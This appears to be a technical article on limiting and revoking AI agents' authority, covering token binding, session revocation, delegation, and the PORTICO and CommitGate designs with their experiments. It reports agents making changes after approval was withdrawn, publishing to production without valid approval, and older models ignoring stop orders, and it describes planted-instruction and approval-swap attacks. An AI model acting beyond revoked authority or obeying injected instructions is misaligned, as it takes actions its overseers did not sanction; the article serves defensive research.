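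The waiting attack depends on a copied token working as well as the original. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard way to prevent this by tying a token to a key that only the client has.

The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With each later request, the client sends the token and a short statement, signed with the private key, that gives the time and the request's type and address. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the public key tied to the token.

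If the shop's noon token had worked this way, a thief who copied it from a log file could not have signed a request. A copied statement would be of little use, because it covers one address and soon expires.

Microsoft's version, called token protection, ties a token to a registered device. According to trackr.live's *Token Protection Binds the PRT, Not the Browser Session AiTM Actually Steals*, it works with Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and two remote-desktop services, but not with applications that run in a browser. A phishing page can still pass the victim's sign-in through to Microsoft and copy the resulting browser session.

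Even with full coverage, a thief who obtains the private key can use the token. The intruder in Drift's AWS environment might have copied the keys along with the tokens, unless Drift had kept the keys in hardware that doesn't release them. Binding a token to a key also doesn't help when the attacker signs in as the victim. usd HeroLab's attacker had Alice's password, so Entra ID would have tied the new token to the attacker's own key.

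Surapani and colleagues identify a further limit for AI agents. The key proves that the agent holds it, but not what the request is for. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, it signs the harmful request with its own key, and the service accepts it.

### Telling services to end a session

Tying a token to a key makes the token harder to steal but doesn't end a session that is no longer safe. Entra ID uses continuous access evaluation, a system of messages to participating services, to end such sessions.

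Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists five events that trigger such a message:

- someone deletes or disables the account
- someone changes or resets the password
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's risk-detection software rates the user as high risk

The service then refuses the token and sends the app back to Entra ID, which checks the user again. Some services also keep a copy of the customer's network rules, so they can refuse a token from an unapproved internet address without waiting for a message.

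Microsoft allows up to 15 minutes for a message to take effect. Insinuator tested four services, measuring each event three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. The network rules worked immediately every time.

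The network rules are the biggest obstacle for a thief who is waiting for Alice's role. If the shop always requires her to connect from its own addresses, a participating service refuses the stolen token from anywhere else, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The five events give less protection, because a thief who only waits may not trigger any of them.

The end of a role isn't on the list either. Insinuator didn't test how losing a role affects a user's existing token, so it is unclear whether the loss takes effect before the token expires. Microsoft warns that changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services, and recommends revoking the user's sessions if the change is urgent. A company could do the same whenever a powerful role ends, though the administrator would then have to sign in again.

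Continuous access evaluation covers few services and doesn't support guest accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes it as complementary to device-bound tokens, because binding aims to stop a thief from using a stolen refresh token to request new access tokens.

Microsoft has extended the mechanism to some accounts used by programs. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft Graph can cut off a disabled, deleted or high-risk program within minutes if the program requested a token that supports this.

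### An agent's first credential

Alice can prove who she is with a password and a phone, but an agent that starts by itself at 03:00 has neither. The shop could store a permanent key for it, but that would bring back standing privilege. Without any credential, the agent can't show the issuing server that it should receive one. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox.

One proposal separates the agent's identity from its authority to act. The first credential proves only which program is running. The platform that started the agent can confirm this from its record of what it launched and on which machine. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, provides such credentials and renews them automatically. The agent receives authority for a particular action only after a server checks the user, the company's policy and the requested action.

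Suppose the shop's accounts agent needs to read one supplier's March invoice. The platform confirms that the request comes from the accounts agent, but this confirmation alone doesn't give access to any files. The issuing server then checks that the manager asked for this work and that the rules allow the agent to read invoices. It returns a token that expires a minute later and gives access only to that invoice, even if a thief copies it.

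This resembles PIM's split between eligible and active roles, but it applies to single actions. PIM's timing would suit an agent badly, because an agent that needed a role for a ten-second change would have to keep it for at least five minutes.

Even with the split, someone who takes over the agent can keep requesting tokens for anything the policy allows, so the policy has to be narrow. Writing a narrow policy is difficult because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, there is no widely adopted way to express a task's purpose so that a server can enforce it. The server can check that the agent may read invoices, but it can't easily check that a particular invoice is relevant to what the manager wanted. It is also harder to vouch for an agent running on a personal laptop than for one running on a company's own servers.

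### What common agent software leaves out

On large tasks, a main agent may hand parts of the work to sub-agents, and each hand-over can give a sub-agent more authority than it needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets eight requirements for systems that delegate work this way, on the assumption that an attacker fully controls what the model writes.

In one assessment, three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of the requirements by default. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met one requirement and part of several others.

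| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Each permission is traceable to a person who granted it | Partly |
| Each hand-over can only narrow the permission | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Partly or no |
| Revocation reaches the services promptly | Partly or no |
| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | Partly or no |
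| Software outside the model makes the access decisions | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi score MCP in two places, and their scores differ on rotation, revocation and the record of actions, so those three rows are uncertain. In both places, they find that MCP does not limit hand-overs. If the shop's main agent can read and edit every account file, MCP does not require it to give a sub-agent a weaker token for reading one invoice.

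These results describe what the software provides before a developer adds anything. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. MCP security may be worse in practice than in the specification. They cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 of the tested servers that used OAuth had at least one flaw in user authentication.

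No existing standard covers all eight requirements. DPoP ties a token to a key but doesn't narrow its permissions. Macaroons, a kind of token, let any holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove, but they only partly tie the token to one program. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines narrower permissions, token binding and a short lifetime at each hand-over.

They built a small program, called a broker, that does combine them and checks each action before a tool carries it out. In 2,000 simulated hand-overs, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when it had a shared bearer token. This difference is largely a result of the design, since the broker allows only the actions written into each token. The tests used no live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the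 same principles.

Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so computing time is no reason to skip it, although a real system would add network delays. The broker resisted 11 direct attacks on its design, but a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. The security of even a narrow token that expires within a minute therefore depends on how reliably the platform identifies the agent.

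## PORTICO and CommitGate: ending an agent's authority on time

A one-minute token lasts too long for an agent that finishes in five seconds and expires too soon for one that needs two minutes. PORTICO, a 2026 design for coding agents, ends access when an event, such as a passing test, shows that the agent has finished the work, rather than after a fixed time.

An agent's access may end while an action is already under way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CommitGate, which checks the agent's authority at the moment the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro also designed PORTICO.

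### A second file for one part of a task

PORTICO is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows or blocks each request. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract for it that lists the files the agent can use from the start, the files it may ask for later, the events that end this extra access, and the things it must never touch.

In PORTICO's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. It can edit `api.py` and that file's tests from the start. The timeout may also affect `serialization.py`, which the agent can request. The contract forbids it to read a note about packaging. The task then runs as follows:

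1. The agent tries to read the packaging note, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent asks for `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO opens a grant and creates a handle, a reference code such as `g0001:r1` that stands for permission to read and edit that one file.
3. On its next turn, the agent sees the handle among its tools and uses it to change the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests for this part of the work. They pass, and the grant closes.
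5. The handle disappears from the agent's tools. If the agent sends it again, PORTICO looks it up and refuses the request before anything happens to the file.

The agent can keep working on `api.py`, because only the extra grant has closed. It may also remember what it read in `serialization.py`, and revoking access can't undo that.

The passing test in step 4 is a closure event, a signal that ends a grant. PORTICO accepts closure events only from sources outside the model, such as tests that PORTICO ran itself, the software that manages the workflow, or a signed-in person. If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask, the grant stays open. A planted instruction therefore can't keep a grant open by getting the agent to say that it is still working.

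Handles work like looked-up tokens. PORTICO keeps the record and also handles every request, which avoids the revocation lag seen at AWS and Google.

### Ten late attempts

The main experiment compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. Under both versions, the agent completed its task in all ten runs and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to use the temporary access again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten.

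Ten runs is a small test, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent samples. The result also follows from the design, since the two versions differed only in whether they closed the grant. It confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents reuse old access in practice.

A further test covered six cases involving more harmful actions. In each, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again after the grant had closed. The second use would have changed a file, altered a repository's records or sent data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the version without revocation allowed them all.

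This protection made some tasks harder to finish. In the main set of repair tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. They succeeded in only 21% of runs when PORTICO limited them to their starting files and didn't let them request temporary access to more.

Closing a grant too early can also stop legitimate work. In one set of tests on real Python projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model under PORTICO, and in all 42 when their access lasted for the whole task. If an agent finds another problem in the second file after the first tests pass, it needs a new grant, and the contract has to provide a way to get one.

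PORTICO's evaluation handled one request at a time. In a system that handles several at once, PORTICO could approve an edit just before the tests pass, and the edit could reach the file just after. To prevent this, the system has to check the handle again immediately before the edit or make the closure wait until any approved edit has finished.

### Checking and acting in one step

Suppose the shop's agent checks the manager's approval for a customer's refund at 12:20:00.000. The manager withdraws the approval ten milliseconds later, and the agent pays the refund ten milliseconds after that. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Checking closer to the payment would shorten the gap, but the manager could still withdraw the approval within it.

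Making the check and the payment one indivisible step removes the gap. A database can do this by locking the approval record until it has recorded the payment. If the manager's withdrawal of approval arrives before the step, the database refuses the payment. If it arrives during the step, it has to wait until the payment is recorded, so the payment was still authorised when it happened.

The same problem arises when agents share a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. If both check the limit before either has bought anything, they can buy two items between them. The system therefore has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in the same step.

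An agent can keep acting after its access is revoked if the service receives the revocation but doesn't enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested gateways between agents and their tools. In 60 valid test runs, 145 actions went through after a gateway had received and stored a revocation but was not enforcing it. None went through when the gateway enforced it.

Santos-Grueiro compared four methods on three small test services that managed browser pages, support tickets and code branches. Each method was tested on 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes.

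| Method | Unauthorised changes that went through |
|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 |
| A separate check just before the change | 9 of 12 |
| A full check inside the service, in the same step as the change | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate followed by that same check | 0 of 12 |

All four methods let the 12 authorised changes through. The separate check failed every time the authority changed after it ran, and it missed forged evidence.

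The third row shows that a service can be just as safe without CommitGate if it already checks everything itself. CommitGate is still useful in practice because it can refuse a request early, report which evidence is missing and choose a valid approval when there are several. It matters more for safety when the service checks only some of the facts and relies on CommitGate for the rest.

### Two approvals that don't add up to one

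Santos-Grueiro calls the rule behind CommitGate commit-time authorization. A change is authorised if, at the moment it takes effect, at least one complete justification for that exact change is valid. In symbols:

authorised(*c*, *σ*) ⇔ ∃ *J* ∈ 𝒞 : valid(*J*, *c*, *σ*)

Here *c* is the exact change, *σ* is the state of the world at that moment, 𝒞 is the set of justifications offered for the change, *J* is one of them, and ∃ means "there is". A justification is valid if it contains every fact the policy requires, each fact comes from the service responsible for it and is still true, and the facts all belong together and apply to *c*.

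An example shows why the facts must belong together. Suppose a customer tells the shop that a kettle arrived broken, and the manager approves a £40 refund. This is approval 3, for version 7 of the support ticket. The customer then adds that they dropped the kettle, which makes the ticket version 8. The assistant manager approves the same refund for version 8, as approval 4, but withdraws that approval after reading the new message.

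| | Is the approval still in force? | Does it apply to the current ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | **Yes** | No, it applies to version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the assistant manager withdrew it | **Yes**, it applies to version 8 |

Neither approval authorises the refund. But if the software checks the two requirements separately, it finds an approval in force (number 3) and evidence that matches the current ticket (from number 4). It then pays the refund, even though no approval in force covers a customer who dropped the kettle.

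The faulty check has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It checks only that each requirement is met by some justification (∀ requirement ∃ *J*), whereas CommitGate requires a single justification that meets them all (∃ *J* ∀ requirement). Each fact therefore carries the identifier of its justification, and CommitGate rejects any combination of facts from different justifications.

If the assistant manager approved version 8 again, the agent could present that approval and pay the refund. The old approval 3 would not block the refund, because one valid justification is enough.

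In a test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check, and a mixture of two approvals got through. Restoring the check blocked it. The mixtures in these tests were all constructed for testing, so there is no evidence yet that this mistake has caused harm in a real product.

### Seventeen approvals that covered less than the action

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about real products that acted outside a user's or operator's approval in other ways. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Claude Code, and two Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

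In five of the 17, something changed between the approval and the action:

| Product | What someone had approved | What changed before it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | The command in the entry |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The contents of the script |
| OpenClaw | A command | Which program the command's name led to |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The folder that a link pointed to |
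| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The operator's policy, which had become stricter |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes the Cursor case, in which an attacker could get a colleague to accept a harmless entry in a shared repository and later replace it with a malicious command. Cursor ran the new command without a warning or another prompt. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes the script case in OpenClaw, where the attack works like the one using altered scripts in Zhang and colleagues' replay experiment.

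The other 12 required no change after the approval, because the approval did not cover the action even when the user gave it. For example, OpenClaw removed extra spaces from a command before showing it to the user but kept them when it ran the command. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) explains that an attacker could add a space to the end of a program's name and so run a different program from the one on the screen. In another case, an approval to run something on one machine also worked on a different machine.

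A shorter lifetime would not have helped in those 12 cases, because even a one-second approval would have covered the wrong action. The product has to show the user the whole action, record it and compare it with what is about to run. Seven of the 17 fixes made the product record or display more detail.

The collection doesn't show how common such flaws are, since most of the advisories concern one product. Santos-Grueiro also left out flaws in which an action needed no approval or an attacker forged the approval.

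### What agents do when their authority changes

An agent could avoid some of these problems by stopping when it learns that an approval no longer applies. To test whether agents do this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local test services. The instructions allowed each agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held.

Partway through a task, the service withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions. In some runs, the agent received no signal. In others, it received a notice with the result of its preparation step or had a tool for checking the current status. Each model had 36 runs of each kind. The table shows how many times it completed the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make.

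| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface blocked some of its runs under a rule against cyberattacks that also catches harmless security work. The remaining runs may not be typical of the full set.

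The first column does not measure disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could not show that its authority had ended. Any agent that finished the task in those runs did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 and Sonnet in 9, so both often relied on what they had read earlier.

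The notice made a large difference. GPT, Sonnet and Fable almost always held back after receiving it, which suggests that they had lacked the information needed to follow the rule. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions with a notice, the model had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

The status tool sharply reduced unauthorised completions only for GPT, the model that used it regularly. GPT checked the status after it changed in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in only 12 runs, and its total fell from 30 to 22. Of the 27 runs it answered, Fable checked in 13 and made an unauthorised change in 17. It is therefore safer to notify agents of a status change than to rely on them to check for one.

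Older models did worse when ordered to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, told agents to halt partway through a server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs, even in the 20 where they acknowledged the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. When the software running the agent enforced the order, all 120 runs stopped, regardless of model. The newer models' response to notices is encouraging, but comparing the two experiments doesn't directly measure progress because they used different tasks and signals.

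Even an agent that obeys every notice can't respond to one that arrives after it has sent its final request, so the service making the change also has to check whether the agent still has authority.

Ordinary tests of agents can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change. Without protection, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma completed every task anyway. The benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

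### Publishing code after losing permission

A coding experiment shows what agents do after a refusal. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test and publish the result. They had separate permissions to publish to production, the version users receive, and to staging, a copy for testing. Their instructions were to use staging if they lost approval for production.

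In some runs, the release service withdrew production approval without warning after the agent had read it. GPT, Sonnet and Fable had 12 such runs between them in which the service did not check the approval again, and they published to production in all 12. The code passed its tests, so nothing about the result looked wrong.

With CommitGate and a final check in the service, none of the 12 corresponding attempts reached production. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. This setup also allowed all 12 production releases whose approval was still in force. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

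The refusal was useful here because the agent had another permitted way to finish its task. In production systems there may be no other way, in which case the agent should stop.

### When another service holds the approval

Locking the approval during a payment is simple when the approval and the ticket are in the same database. It is harder when separate services store them, because the ticket service cannot stop the approval service from changing its records.

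CommitGate uses a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact change to one version of a ticket. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the change in a single step, so the agent can't use the reservation twice or for a different change.

However, a reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was due to expire at time 12. The owner revoked the approval at time 11, but the ticket service accepted the reservation until time 12 and refused it at time 13. This is another case of residual authority, limited only by the reservation's expiry time.

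The machine-checked proof for CommitGate shows that the delay between issuing and using a reservation is at most *τ* + 2*ε*, where *τ* is the reservation's lifetime and *ε* is the most that either service's clock can differ from a shared reference. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to within one millisecond, the maximum delay is 1.002 seconds.

Legitimate changes can fail if a reservation's lifetime is very short. In one desktop test with 16 workers sharing a program, almost none could use a 100-millisecond reservation in time, because the typical delay was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds. With the services on two cloud machines, about 97% of changes to separate tickets then finished within 100 milliseconds, and practically all finished within 300.

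The reservations did not help when all 16 workers tried to change the same ticket. The first change created a new version, and the other 15 reservations applied to the old one. Those workers would have had to read the ticket again and get new approvals.

On average, CommitGate lengthened the initial check by 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds and the whole process by less than one millisecond, out of a total of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that used the same reservations and final checks, so the figures don't include the time those steps would add to a system without them. That time would make up much more of the total than CommitGate's own delay.

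### Actions and facts that the checks miss

Both designs work only if every relevant action passes through them. PORTICO can refuse a request to edit a file, but it can't stop a program that reaches the file another way. CommitGate can't protect a ticket if an administrator's script writes directly to the database. Santos-Grueiro proved that no unauthorised change can occur in the model of CommitGate if every change goes through the final check and the policy is complete. A second set of proofs shows that unauthorised changes can occur if either condition fails.

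A complete policy is hard to write. For example, a policy catches the rewritten OpenClaw script only if it covers the script's contents as well as the command. PORTICO has a similar weakness, because a contract that wrongly lists a sensitive file as available on request will let the agent open it.

Many invalid actions can get through when the policy leaves facts out. In an independent test reported in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) rebuilt an earlier version of CommitGate, then called CommitGuard, and ran it against 2,560 simulated attacks. It let through 44.5% of the invalid actions. Shu's own design let through 25%, and another system, CONTINUITY, let through none.

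Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's reconstruction used a different policy and a different final service, and that the attacks involved facts that policy didn't cover, such as where a piece of data came from. The objection is reasonable, and the attacks were part of CONTINUITY's test suite, which may have favoured CONTINUITY. But a company that installed CommitGate with an incomplete policy would be exposed in the same way.

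Checking everything also causes problems, because harmless changes then block legitimate work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of check on a database while other programs were changing it. The strictest refused an action if anything had changed, and it blocked 100% of the actions that were still safe. A check on the record's version number blocked 80%. A check on only the facts that mattered blocked none, but it missed all five additional hazards that its rules did not cover.

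CommitGate had the same trade-off in the LangChain tests, where each approval applied to a whole version of a ticket. All five models sent two approved changes together at least once. The first change created a new version, so CommitGate refused the second, although nobody else had changed the ticket. A policy that named only the fields relevant to the second change could have allowed it.

Work that an agent has already handed to another system can also continue after the agent's authority is revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The owner then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees that the agent's program has stopped, but the queued job can still run and use the reservation. In their tests, cancelling the task or revoking its authority at the source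 did not stop such jobs unless the system due to run them also refused work from the cancelled task.
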